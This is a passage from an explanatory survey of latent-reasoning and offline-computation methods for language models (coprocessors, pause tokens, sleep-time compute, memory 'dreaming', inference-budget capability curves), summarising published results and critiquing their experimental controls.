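| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 21.38 | 24.72 | 26.76 | 31.43 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 52.00 | 52.34 | 54.61 | 56.70 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 50.26 | 53.24 | 54.44 | 54.44 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.50 | 17.00 | 17.18 | 18.56 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 60.29 | 61.43 | 62.05 | 62.23 |
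| PIQA (everyday physics) | 78.18 | 78.94 | 78.94 | 79.00 |
| BBH (varied hard tasks) | 42.22 | 42.53 | 42.48 | 42.64 |

Scores rose most on GSM8K, by ten points, and rose by nearly five on MMLU. On nine of the 17 benchmarks, 64 embeddings added less than 2.1 points. With four embeddings, five scores fell slightly.

Liu and colleagues also compared their method with pause tokens, which Goyal and colleagues introduced in 2023. A pause token is an extra input token with a trained embedding, placed between the question and the answer to give the model more positions to compute in. Training usually leaves these tokens out of the loss, as *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026) explains, so the model does not learn to write them. With 32 added vectors each, the coprocessor's embeddings gave a perplexity of 10.60 and a GSM8K score of 26.76%, while pause tokens gave 11.63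 and 22.37%. Gemma alone had a perplexity of 10.96, so pause tokens made its predictions worse and were a weak baseline for the perplexity comparison.

The comparison with written reasoning is also limited. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised GSM8K accuracy only to 23.20%, a smaller gain than 16 embeddings gave. But Gemma-2 2B was not trained to reason at length, and models with that training gain far more from writing out their reasoning.

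### One call at the end of the prompt

In all the benchmark tests, the system called the coprocessor once, after the whole prompt, and the frozen model waited for the result, so the computation was online. Every question got the same number of embeddings.

Liu and colleagues describe two further uses their design would allow. The coprocessor could work offline or alongside the frozen model, improving the cache while no one is waiting. The system could also skip the coprocessor when a cache needs no extra work, which would make the computation adaptive. Both are possible because the frozen model works normally without the added embeddings. But the benchmarks included neither use, and the paper gives no rule for deciding which caches to skip.

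The perplexity results offer some support for offline use. During training, the coprocessor never sees the text that follows, yet its embeddings help with tokens some distance away. If it ran alongside the frozen model, its embeddings would arrive a few tokens late, but they could still help because the benefit lasts for 32 tokens. The results are much weaker evidence for preparing the bakery's delivery note before anyone has asked about it, because in the benchmark tests the coprocessor had already seen the question. Preparing context as text or as changed weights raises the same problem.

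### Equal training data and a single-model control

The coprocessor trained on about 210 billion tokens of text, but the Gemma model in the comparison got no further training. Gemma and the coprocessor together also have twice as many parameters as Gemma alone. In *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked whether the gains would hold in a stricter comparison.

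They used two smaller models, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and Qwen3 with 0.6 billion, and added 16 embeddings. Besides their own version of the coprocessor design, they tested two changes to it. One kept the first model frozen but added the coprocessor's keys and values to its cache at every layer. The other kept the original way of passing embeddings but trained both models together, so that the first model could learn to use the coprocessor's output.

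They compared these systems with two single models. One was the original model, trained further on the same amount of text. The other, the soft-embedding control, got the same further training but with 16 trainable vectors added to its input, so it had as many extra positions as the two-model systems but no coprocessor.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on five general benchmarks, and accuracy on GSM8K after separate training for that task with 12 embeddings.

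| System | GPT-2, general | Qwen3, general | GPT-2, GSM8K | Qwen3, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, further training | 47.5 | 40.7 | – | – |
| One model, soft embeddings | 48.1 | 40.7 | 26.5 | 38.5 |
| Original coprocessor design | 44.8 | 42.8 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Coprocessor's cache added | 46.3 | 47.2 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| Both models trained together | 48.5 | 49.4 | 31.5 | 38.6 |

Coda-Forno and colleagues' version of the original design lowered GPT-2's perplexity by about 2 compared with the untouched model, but further training of GPT-2 alone on the same text lowered it more. The soft-embedding control also came close to the best two-model system on perplexity, on GPT-2's general benchmarks and on GSM8K with Qwen3. They conclude that the coprocessor mostly adds computation, and does so inefficiently.

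Two of the four columns don't fit this conclusion well. On GSM8K, GPT-2 did five points better with a jointly trained coprocessor than with soft embeddings. For Qwen3 on general benchmarks, the difference was 8.7 points. The Qwen3 result is hard to interpret because further training had damaged the single model. It scored 26.6% on HellaSwag, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%.

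In another test, a single GPT-2 with about 250 million parameters reached a lower perplexity than two jointly trained models with the same total number of parameters. The single model had an advantage because its weights had trained as one unit from the start, while the coprocessor began with random weights.

### How far the challenge applies to Gemma

The two studies differ in several ways that could affect the result. Liu and colleagues used Gemma-2 2B, which is more than three times as large as the larger of Coda-Forno's models. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 40 billion tokens and Qwen3 on 8 billion, compared with 210 billion in the original. They wrote their own training code because Liu and colleagues had not released theirs. They could not see how the original trained everything in one forward pass, so they used three.

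The equal-data objection is probably weaker for Gemma. GPT-2 and Qwen3 continued training on a collection of educational web pages that was new to them in that form, and adapting to it could lower perplexity by itself. Gemma's coprocessor trained on the same data as Gemma. Gemma had already seen 2 trillion tokens, so another 200 billion would probably not have raised its GSM8K score by ten points.

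The soft-embedding control is also a poor match for the original experiment, in which Liu and colleagues wanted to improve a model without changing it. The control changes all the model's weights, which makes it a fair comparison only for the jointly trained pair. A suitable control for the original experiment would train only the added vectors. Their pause-token comparison came closest, but its poor perplexity leaves doubt about how well it worked.

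Therefore, neither study shows how much of Gemma's improvement depends on the coprocessor. A test at Gemma's scale would need a well-trained control with the same number of added vectors, and ideally a single model with as many parameters as Gemma and the coprocessor combined.

### More embeddings without more reliable reasoning

Coda-Forno and colleagues found that perplexity kept falling as they added embeddings, while accuracy on GSM8K stayed about the same or fell. Qwen3's accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, dropped from about 28% with two embeddings to below 20% with 16.

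They also used Countdown, a puzzle of adjustable difficulty in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 19, 36, 55 and 7 can make 65 (55 + 36 − 7 − 19). Accuracy fell sharply as the puzzles went from three numbers to five. Adding up to eight extra embeddings helped a little, but 16 did worse than eight.

Gemma's score on GSM8K rose steadily, but most of the gain came with 32 and 64 embeddings. At 16, where the reasoning tests on the smaller models stopped, Gemma had gained only 3.3 points, so the two sets of results may not conflict.

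The embeddings may add little because they duplicate one another. Coda-Forno and colleagues measured how much of one embedding's variation across inputs lay in the same directions as another's. The average was 98.7% after training on general text and 91.4% after training on GSM8K. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found a related problem in Coconut, a method that feeds a model's last hidden vector back as its next input. Coconut's latent tokens mostly acted as placeholders and contained little information that the researchers could interpret.

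To make the embeddings differ, Coda-Forno and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × average squared cosine similarity between different embeddings

The penalty is zero when all the embeddings are perpendicular to one another. Setting λ = 3 raised accuracy on four-number Countdown puzzles from 51.1% to 62.6% with 16 embeddings, and adding embeddings improved accuracy again. But the penalty worsened perplexity on general text and did not help on GSM8K. Overlapping embeddings thus seem to suit text prediction, even where they limit the search for a solution.

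### Pause tokens without a coprocessor

Pause tokens have the same input embeddings for every question, which Liu and colleagues argue puts them at a disadvantage. But a pause token attends to the question at every layer, so the keys and values it adds to the cache still depend on the question. Training may therefore matter more than whether a second model produces the vectors.

*Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (Aichberger and Hochreiter, 2026) presents *Reasoning in Memory*, a method in which a single model uses short blocks of special tokens. In the first training stage, the model predicts the next step of a worked solution after each block without seeing the earlier steps in writing, so it has to store what it needs in the blocks. In the second stage, it predicts the final answer after every block. At inference, it processes all the blocks in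 one pass.

With this training, Llama 3.2 3B solved 48.8% of GSM8K problems, compared with 36.2% when trained to answer directly, 41.3% with Coconut and 66.9% when trained on written steps. The first token of the answer took 28 milliseconds with the blocks and 754 with written steps. On the 1-billion-parameter version, the blocks gave 42.1% and written steps 49.1%, a smaller gap. Aichberger and Hochreiter didn't compare their blocks with a coprocessor, but their results show that a single model can gain considerable accuracy from fixed tokens.

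Some large models answer more accurately when given meaningless extra tokens, even without training to use them. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots or counting sequences between the question and the answer. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gain was much smaller on sums of two remembered facts, where DeepSeek V3 went from 21% to 24%. Qwen3 480B improved slightly on one task and not at all on addition. Earlier studies had found little or no benefit without special training, so the ability may depend on the model's scale or on how it was trained.

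The extra tokens helped only when placed after the question. Tokens placed before the question can't attend to it, so they can't add computation specific to it. An offline coprocessor would have the same limit and would have to produce embeddings useful for many possible questions.

### Rewriting the cache in place

A latent embedding adds an entry to the cache without changing the existing ones. In *Bottlenecked Transformers*, Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025) change the existing entries instead. They argue that ordinary training encourages a model to keep details of the text that it needed only for earlier predictions. Rewriting the cache solely for future predictions might remove these details and help the model generalize.

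Their system adds a Cache Processor, a set of small transformer blocks, one for each layer of the main model. The processor runs whenever the model writes a line break, which marks the end of a reasoning step:

1. At each layer, select the cache entries for the step just finished, and the 32 older entries that this step attended to most.
2. Pass the selected keys and values through that layer's block. Each entry can use information from all the others, including later ones.
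3. Add the resulting corrections to the selected entries and leave the rest unchanged.
4. Continue writing from the revised cache.

For a key k at a given layer, the correction is

new k = k + σ(g) × Δk

and values change in the same way. Δk is the block's output, and σ(g) is a trained factor between 0 and 1 that starts small, so the processor can't disrupt the model before it has learned anything useful. Training has two stages. The main model first learns from worked mathematics solutions. Its weights are then frozen, and the processor learns to make the next reasoning step more likely.

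The table gives accuracy in percent. The pause-token models had 16 pause tokens after each question.

| Model | GSM8K, fine-tuned | GSM8K, pause tokens | GSM8K, Cache Processor | MATH, fine-tuned | MATH, Cache Processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 53.75 | 52.92 | 57.01 | 26.68 | 29.08 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.80 | 30.02 | 32.97 | 11.76 | 12.72 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.78 | 48.07 | 51.33 | 18.40 | 20.90 |
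| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.28 | 69.22 | 71.87 | 31.88 | 31.96 |

Llama 3.2 1B had the largest gain on any of the seven benchmarks, 6.6 points on arithmetic word problems. The 8-billion-parameter model gained less than the other models on GSM8K and almost nothing on MATH.

These comparisons are biased towards the Cache Processor, because its system had two rounds of training and the fine-tuned model had only one. Oomerjee and colleagues therefore trained both on Llama 3.2 1B for the same number of rounds, from one to eight. The processor still usually scored higher on GSM8K and three other benchmarks, but ordinary fine-tuning tended to do better on MATH and a set of theorem-based questions. They suggest that revising only 32 older entries may weaken access to formulas from earlier in a solution. Consistent with this, revising 256 entries raised the processor's MATH score from 12.72% to 13.34%.

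The processor changed the values noticeably but the keys very little, so it mostly altered what the model retrieved from an entry rather than how the model found it. Oomerjee and colleagues could not measure the information in such a large cache, so it is unknown whether the processor removed unnecessary detail. They also did not compare their method with a coprocessor.

Added tokens can also save memory and time in long reasoning by shrinking the cache. *AbridgeKV* (Cai, Yang et al., 2026) trains a model to condense each finished block of its reasoning into the keys and values of a few pause tokens, then deletes the block's original entries. This makes the cache 3.5 times smaller per sequence, and a fully loaded chip finishes a problem 3.2 times as fast. A coprocessor's embeddings, by contrast, take up memory to improve the answer.

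### Tests on larger models in 2026

No published study appears to have repeated the coprocessor experiment on a model larger than Gemma-2 2B. The closest test, *INTACT* (Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues, October 2026), covers frozen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its encoder has 107 million parameters, far fewer than a coprocessor. The encoder reads the frozen model's last-layer vectors and adds 16 latent embeddings in four blocks of four. The frozen model processes each block before the encoder produces the next, so later blocks can build on earlier ones.

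Training also differs from the original method. The encoder first learns to produce blocks that affect the model as the opening steps of a written solution would. It then goes through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The frozen model still writes out the rest of its reasoning after the embeddings.

On GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B improved from 75.8% to 79.3% and wrote 195 tokens on average instead of 261. Time per problem fell by 19%, including the time to produce the embeddings. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 72.3% to 83.6%, but about half of that gain may be due to formatting, since the frozen model scored 78.4% when the prompt used its normal chat format.

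Tire and colleagues also ran the kind of control the Gemma experiment lacked. They kept the model frozen and replaced the encoder's output with 16 trained vectors that were the same for every question. The table gives average accuracy in percent for Llama 3.2 3B on 12 benchmarks, after training on a mixture of mathematics, science and code.

| System | Mathematics | Science | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
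| Frozen model alone | 68.8 | 57.4 | 42.6 |
| Same vectors for every question | 70.9 | 64.6 | 48.5 |
| Vectors produced for each question | 71.1 | 73.6 | 61.6 |

In mathematics, the fixed vectors did almost as well as the encoder, which agrees with most of Coda-Forno's results. In science and common sense, they achieved less than half of the encoder's gain, so producing vectors for each question clearly helped there. A separate test on Llama 3.1 8B shows that the embeddings carry information about the question in mathematics too. When the researchers swapped in embeddings made for a different question, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.4% to 70.9%, slightly below the frozen model's score.

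Producing the blocks in sequence also helped, mainly by shortening the answers. When the encoder produced all four blocks in one call, as a coprocessor does, GSM8K accuracy was 82.0% instead of 84.4%, and the model wrote 522 tokens per problem instead of 269. Writing the extra tokens can therefore take more time than the single call saves.

Fine-tuning the model remains a strong alternative when its weights may change. Llama 3.2 3B reached 82.9% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on the mixture of subjects, compared with 79.3% for the frozen model with an encoder trained on mathematics. When both methods were trained on the mixture, fine-tuning scored higher on average in mathematics and slightly higher in science, but the encoder scored 6.2 points higher on common sense, which the training data did not cover.

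## Preparing context and memory before the question arrives

A coprocessor could improve a stored cache before anyone has asked about it, but the Gemma experiments did not test this. In April 2025, researchers at Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, tested the same idea with ordinary text. Their method, *Sleep-time Compute*, has a model work on a document while no user is waiting and write notes that may help with later questions. This can greatly reduce the computation needed once a question arrives. The effect on total computation depends on how many questions follow and how well the notes anticipate them.

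### Splitting a problem into context and question

The method has three steps:

1. The software gives the model a context, such as a document or a code repository, without a question. It asks the model to predict what might come next and to work out results that could be useful.
2. The model writes a new version of the context that includes its conclusions. It can revise this version up to ten times.
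3. When a question arrives, the model receives the new version instead of the original and answers with a small token budget.

Standard benchmarks present context and question together, so the researchers split existing problems into a context and a question. Stateful GSM-Symbolic contains 7,500 school mathematics problems, harder variants of those in GSM8K. In one, Sofia has 33 building blocks, 5 stuffed animals, twice as many action figures as blocks and animals combined, 12 crayons, 9 pages of 13 stickers each, and 28 stacking rings. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, bringing her total to 320. The question, which the model sees only later, is how many balls were in the tube. Offline, the model can add up everything else to get 33 + 5 + 76 + 12 + 117 + 28 = 271. Online, it only has to calculate 320 − 271 = 49.

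Stateful AIME contains 60 competition problems from 2024 and 2025. The last sentence of each problem is the question, and everything before it is the context. A few problems have only one sentence, so the model has no context to work on in advance.

Separating the context from the question would mean little if the context revealed the question. To check this, the researchers had the models guess the most likely question from the context alone and answer it. This method scored far lower than sleep-time compute on both datasets.

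### A fifth of the online tokens

On Stateful GSM-Symbolic, the researchers tested GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, which were not trained to reason at length. They varied the number of online tokens with prompts that ranged from "answer in one sentence" to "double-check your reasoning". On Stateful AIME, they tested the reasoning models o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

With notes prepared offline, the models reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the online tokens on both datasets, except for o1, which gained little. Preparing notes also worked better than making several attempts with the same number of online tokens, even when a perfect verifier picked the right answer, though this result came mostly from small token budgets. On Stateful GSM-Symbolic with a large budget, models without notes did slightly better, perhaps because the notes contained material irrelevant to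 the question.

The factor of five excludes the tokens written offline, so it measures only the work that remains while the user waits. The total work may well have risen.

More offline work raised accuracy further for a similar number of online tokens, by up to 13% on Stateful GSM-Symbolic and 18% on Stateful AIME. The GPT-4o models did the extra work by writing several sets of notes in parallel, and were then given all of them. Five sets generally worked better than ten. For o1 and o3-mini, the extra work came from a higher effort setting during preparation.

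### When preparation pays for itself

Suppose preparation takes P tokens and reduces the online tokens per answer from B to b. If an online token costs t times as much as an offline one, the preparation has paid for itself after

n = P / (t × (B − b))

questions. Take an invented case in which 20,000 offline tokens reduce each answer from 5,000 tokens to 1,000. At equal prices, the break-even point is 20,000 / 4,000 = 5 questions. If online tokens cost ten times as much, each answer saves the equivalent of 40,000 offline tokens, and the preparation pays off on the first question. The table gives total costs in units of one offline token.

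| Questions | No notes, equal prices | Notes, equal prices | No notes, online ×10 | Notes, online ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 21,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 250,000 | 70,000 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 500,000 | 120,000 |

The researchers assumed the factor of ten, based on the higher price of low-latency serving. Some difference in cost is realistic, because offline work can wait until chips have spare capacity and can run in large batches.

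They applied this price to a third dataset, for which o3-mini had generated roughly ten additional questions per context. When ten questions shared a context, the average cost per question was up to 2.5 times lower than in the single-question baseline. Preparation was less favourable when there were few questions per context. Real users may ask questions that o3-mini would not generate, so the saving could be smaller in practice.

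### Predictable questions

The researchers measured how predictable each question was by the probability that another model, Llama 2 70B, assigned to it given the context. They sorted the Stateful GSM-Symbolic problems into five groups by predictability. Preparing notes improved the model's accuracy more on more predictable questions.

In one set, the most predictable question was how many grapes a field's owner could harvest in two years, given a description of the field and its yearly harvest. The least predictable question followed a description of a walk to a shop and asked how much time was left if the walkers had already wasted 48 minutes on coffee, which the description had not mentioned. The researchers note that the predictable questions were also much simpler, so difficulty may partly explain the result. They ran this comparison only at the smallest online budget, where notes help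 most.

The figure 369 in the bakery's notes would be the full answer to "How many rolls can we sell?", but it would save only one step if the employee asked whether the rolls will last until Thursday.

### A test on code repositories

For a more realistic test, the researchers collected 33 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from two open-source projects. Each added a feature and changed at least three files. Before seeing the target request, the agent could read related requests, explore the repository and summarize what it had learned. The comparison agent received the same related requests, but only when it was given the task.

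Preparation reduced online token use by a factor of up to about 1.5 at low budgets, but the agent without preparation did better at high budgets. The prepared agent tended to edit more files, including some that did not need changing.

This evidence is weak. The score measured whether the agent changed the right files, not whether the new feature worked. The researchers also chose the preparatory material for its similarity to each target request, whereas an assistant preparing overnight would have to work without information about which part of the repository the next day's task will involve.

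### Storing the result in fast weights

Notes take up space in the prompt, and the model has to read them for every question. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) instead store the result of offline work in the network itself. An earlier paper, *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) by Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, proposes alternating "wake" and "sleep" phases throughout a model's life so that it can keep learning after training. Lee, McLeish and colleagues first released their paper under the same title in May 2026, and renamed it because the title was already taken.

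Lee and colleagues use hybrid models, in which some layers have attention and others have a running state like Mamba's. The running state is a matrix S of fixed size, also called fast weights because it changes with every token while the trained weights stay the same. In a simple version, each token updates it with its key k and value v:

S becomes α × S + β × v kᵀ

Here α sets how much of the old content to keep and β how much of the new to add. To read from the matrix, the layer multiplies it by a query q. The new term contributes v × (k · q), so a value has more weight in the result if its key matches the query.

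The attention layers can see only a window of L tokens. When the window is full, the model "sleeps":

1. It runs the tokens in the window through its layers N times. Each pass starts from the previous pass's output and updates the fast weights again.
2. It clears the KV cache.
3. It continues with the next window and the updated fast weights. When it has to answer, it uses one ordinary pass per token.

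With N = 1, this is an ordinary hybrid model. Training runs the whole procedure and adjusts the model to improve its later answers, which teaches it what to store. For a 2-billion-parameter model, four passes over 2,000 tokens take about as many FLOPs as generating 8,000 tokens, but each pass can process many tokens in parallel.

### What additional passes achieved

Lee and colleagues first tested models on Rule 110, a fixed rule for updating a row of zeros and ones. The model reads four rows of 24 digits, one per window. Once it can no longer see the rows, it must give the first digit of each after 32 updates. After almost 5 billion training tokens, the model with one pass was right about 10% of the time, close to guessing. Models with two passes reached about 20%, and those with three or four reached more than 30%. All of them had the same amount of information to store, so the one-pass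 model seems to have lacked computation more than memory.

In the second task, Depo, the model reads a shuffled list of links that form a circle of up to 75 points, and must later name the point that lies a given number of links after another. The one-pass model made little progress on questions of four links or more, and the two-pass model stalled at eight. Only the four-pass model began to learn questions with 16 links.

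The third task, GSM-Infinite, consists of word problems that are 2,000 to 3,300 tokens long. Much of the text is distracting detail. Lee and colleagues added running-state layers to Ouro 1.4B, then fine-tuned it and Jet-Nemotron 2B. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The table gives accuracy by the number of arithmetic operations a problem requires.

| Model | Passes | Six operations | Eight operations |
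|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-Nemotron 2B | 1 | 74.2% | 35.1% |
| Jet-Nemotron 2B | 6 | 81.2% | 38.8% |
| Ouro 1.4B | 1 | 41.9% | 21.0% |
| Ouro 1.4B | 4 | 61.5% | 27.2% |

Ouro gained more, possibly because its original training already used repeated layers. On easier problems, the number of passes often made little difference. But with a much smaller sliding window of 512 tokens, extra passes raised Ouro's accuracy on two-operation problems from 59.6% to 90.5%. In that setting, they also seem to have helped the model store and find the relevant facts.

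Only Depo tests preparation for an unknown question. In Rule 110, the model always has to give the digit at the same position after the same number of updates, and in GSM-Infinite the question comes before the text, so the model has already read it when it processes the text. The comparisons also keep the training text equal but not the computation. Training computation grows roughly in proportion to N, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether a one-pass model with more training would have done as well.

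### Additional passes without clearing the cache

Lee, Zhang and colleagues applied the method to ordinary transformers with up to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on web text, in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (November 2026). Their models keep the whole context. After every 256 tokens, the model runs the finished window through its layers again and revises the keys and values in the cache. A trained gate sets how much of each old entry to keep.

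On code from repositories created in 2025, a model without these extra passes needed 16,000 tokens of context to reach a certain loss. A model that made two passes in total reached the same loss with 2.10 times less context, and one that made four passes needed 2.39 times less. The advantage was greatest just after each revision and grew as context accumulated. Before the first revision, the models with extra passes did slightly worse than the one without.

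With a prompt of 128,000 tokens, the revisions added 2.6% to decoding time for two passes and 7.6% for four, but prefill and training each took about twice as much computation with two passes and four times as much with four. A user who sends a long prompt and waits for the reply would notice the slower prefill. If the text is available earlier, the system could do the prefill in advance, and Lee, Zhang and colleagues suggest using idle periods for it. They did not test this or compare models with equal training computation.

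### Background memory in ChatGPT and Claude

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both offer background processing of memory, which they call "dreaming". Like sleep-time compute, it produces text that the model reads later. It draws mainly on past conversations and is meant to make later answers better informed rather than shorter.

ChatGPT has had a memory since April 2024. At first it saved notes only during a conversation, usually when the user asked it to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that a background process has also drawn on the chat history since April 2025, and announces a new version that compiles the memory from many conversations and updates it over time. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went. Users can read and correct a summary of what the system has stored.

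OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT recalls facts about a user, follows the user's preferences and keeps its information current. According to Inbenta's *OpenAI ChatGPT Dreaming V3 Doubles Memory Recall, Rolls Out to All Users* (2026), OpenAI's figure for factual recall rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 82.8% with the new one. Aesop Academy (2026) gives 67.9% for the 2025 system. These are OpenAI's own tests of three complete memory systems, so they don't isolate the effect of working in the background or measure whether answers need fewer tokens.

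OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* describes a second feature that does research in advance. It investigates topics overnight for Pro subscribers, based on their chats, memory and feedback, and presents the results in the morning. With permission, it can also read their email and calendar.

In May 2026, Anthropic launched dreaming for developers who build agents with Claude, and it still describes the feature as a research preview. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a dream reads an existing store of notes and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new findings added. This takes from minutes to a few hours. Anthropic charges its standard token prices for dreaming, so the equal-price columns in the table above apply to developers who also pay standard prices for the answers.

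Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that completion rates at Harvey, a legal software company, rose about sixfold in its own tests. The rate must therefore have started below 17%, but the result is hard to interpret without the task set or the exact starting rate.

In one experiment from Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), Claude worked through about 350,000 internal documents from a software company and built a wiki of linked notes. InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) reports that Claude's score on 25 test questions rose from 13% to 48% over 128 sessions. On questions that required several documents, accuracy was 87% with the wiki and 73% with ordinary search.

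The wiki's advantage over search alone varied by task, and this comparison is more informative than one with an unfinished wiki. PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria on 25 questions with both the wiki and search, and 53% with search alone. On a task where finding a single document was usually enough, the wiki had no clear benefit, although building and maintaining it still took computation.

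### Work that nobody uses

The break-even calculation assumes that the notes help with every question. If they help with only one question in four, the break-even point at equal token prices rises from five questions to 20. Users may also never ask about some contexts. If each context gets at most one question and online tokens cost ten times as much as preparation tokens, preparation saves money only if users ask about more than half of the prepared contexts.

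Results that Pulse prepares in advance can go unused. Pulse deletes them after a day unless the user saves or responds to them, and OpenAI warns that it may offer tips for a project the user has already finished. OpenAI has not published how many of the results people use.

A system could prepare only the contexts that are likely to lead to predictable questions, but *Sleep-time Compute* leaves open how to identify them. The problem is similar to deciding how many attempts to give each question, except that the system has to judge the value of the work before seeing the question.

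### Notes that are out of date or too many

Prepared conclusions are correct only while the facts behind them stay the same. A note made in the morning that a bakery has 369 rolls for sale is wrong by the afternoon if the bakery sells 50 at noon. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asked for a restaurant in Singapore. With its older memory, ChatGPT suggested takeaway food in Singapore after the user had gone home.

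Saving everything makes such notes hard to find and remove. In Anthropic's tests with the video game Pokémon Red, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 413 files of notes in about 10,000 steps and won one badge, while Claude Fable 5 kept about ten files and won four. Fable 5 is also a much stronger model, so the notes explain only part of the difference. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) reports that loading too many notes at the start of a session also makes the model follow its instructions less well. Letta found that strong models removed outdated entries when they reorganized a memory, whereas weaker ones made small edits and left contradictions in place.

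*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes current systems as alternating between storing everything and deleting so much that they lose rare but vital facts, because they have to judge importance without knowing what they will need later. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) proposes to learn this judgement by training a separate model to reorganize an agent's notes. It scores that model by how well the agent then does on tasks that weren't used to create the notes.

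### Errors that later answers inherit

A mistake in the notes can spoil every answer that relies on them, while a mistake in online reasoning usually spoils only one. Suppose the bakery's notes give the number of good rolls as 396 instead of 369. Ten employees who ask about stock, prices or deliveries may then all get wrong answers, and a majority vote among several attempts won't help because every attempt starts from the same wrong number.

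In one of Anthropic's Pokémon experiments, for example, Claude recorded the wrong location for a building near a cave. This error made it misjudge its own position and keep returning to a route it had already explored. During dreaming, Claude compared the note with the original record of the game and corrected the note. According to InternetUA, it then got through the cave and reached the next city, while the version with the uncorrected notes never did.

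That correction was possible because the original record still existed. Anthropic's product likewise leaves the old store unchanged, so developers can review the new one and discard it if they choose. A model that has cleared its KV cache and kept only fast weights has no original text to check against unless the software stores it elsewhere.

The model can also check the notes when it answers, but this uses some of the computation that the notes saved. In *Sleep-time Compute*, the prompts for short answers told the model not to recompute anything already in the notes. Only the most thorough prompt told it to recalculate each number before using it. The offline prompt increased the risk of error by telling the model, when uncertain, to write down the most likely conclusion as a new fact. Marking these guesses as unverified would let the model rely on the rest of its notes and use its online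 tokens to check the guesses.

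## Measuring capability as a function of the inference budget

A model's benchmark score depends on how many tokens the evaluator allowed, so a single score can't show how much extra computation for reasoning, further attempts or notes improves the results. A capability curve shows this by plotting performance against the token budget. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published such curves for seven benchmarks in 2026. Performance usually rose with the budget, but on many tasks each further gain of the same size required multiplying the number of tokens by a constant factor.

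### From recorded runs to a curve

An evaluator can get the whole curve from one set of long runs:

1. Choose tasks with a reliable check, and set a token limit well above the usual one.
2. Run the model on each task several times, and record how many tokens it has used when it first gives a right answer.
3. For any budget B, count a run as a success if it gave a right answer within B tokens.
4. Plot the share of successes against B, with B on a logarithmic axis.

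Suppose an agent makes five attempts to fix a bug in a bakery's ordering software. Three succeed, after 0.4, 1.5 and 6 million tokens, and the other two never succeed. An evaluator who stopped every run at 1 million tokens would report a success rate of 20%. Stopping at 2 million would give 40%, and stopping at 10 million would give 60%.

The alternative to taking the curve from long runs is to start separate runs at each budget. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that the two methods give the same results only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the budget it expects. An agent that knows it has little time may choose a quicker approach, so a curve taken from long runs can understate what the model would achieve on a small budget.

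### One protocol for seven benchmarks

AISI's main study is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026). It covers 12 models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between April 2025 and April 2026, though no benchmark has results for all 12. The researchers ran six models on five benchmarks under identical conditions. For two cybersecurity benchmarks, they reused AISI's earlier results, which cover ten models on one and five on the other.

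The agents had much larger budgets than usual. When the context exceeded 130,000 tokens, the model summarized its earlier work and continued from the summary. It could submit up to 999 answers per run. The software reported whether each answer was right in one condition, and only confirmed that it had saved the answer in the other. Each model made five runs per task in each condition. A run ended early if a small judge model found that the agent had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

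The budgets count tokens the model reads as well as tokens it writes. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues equate 250 turns with about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn, so most of the total is presumably earlier text that the agent rereads every turn. A KV cache can avoid reprocessing much of that text, so applying the 2N rule to these totals would greatly overstate the computation.

The gain in the next table is the average increase, in percentage points, from the largest commonly used budget to the study's limit. The last column shows the number of models whose curves were still rising at that limit.

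| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Limit | Gain | Still rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | mostly newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 1 or 2 of 6 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 6 of 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real programs) | 100 | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 3 of 6 |
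| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 0 of 6 |
| Cyber CTFs (short hacking tasks) | 71 | – | 50M | – | 10 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | 1 | – | 100M | – | 3 of 5 |

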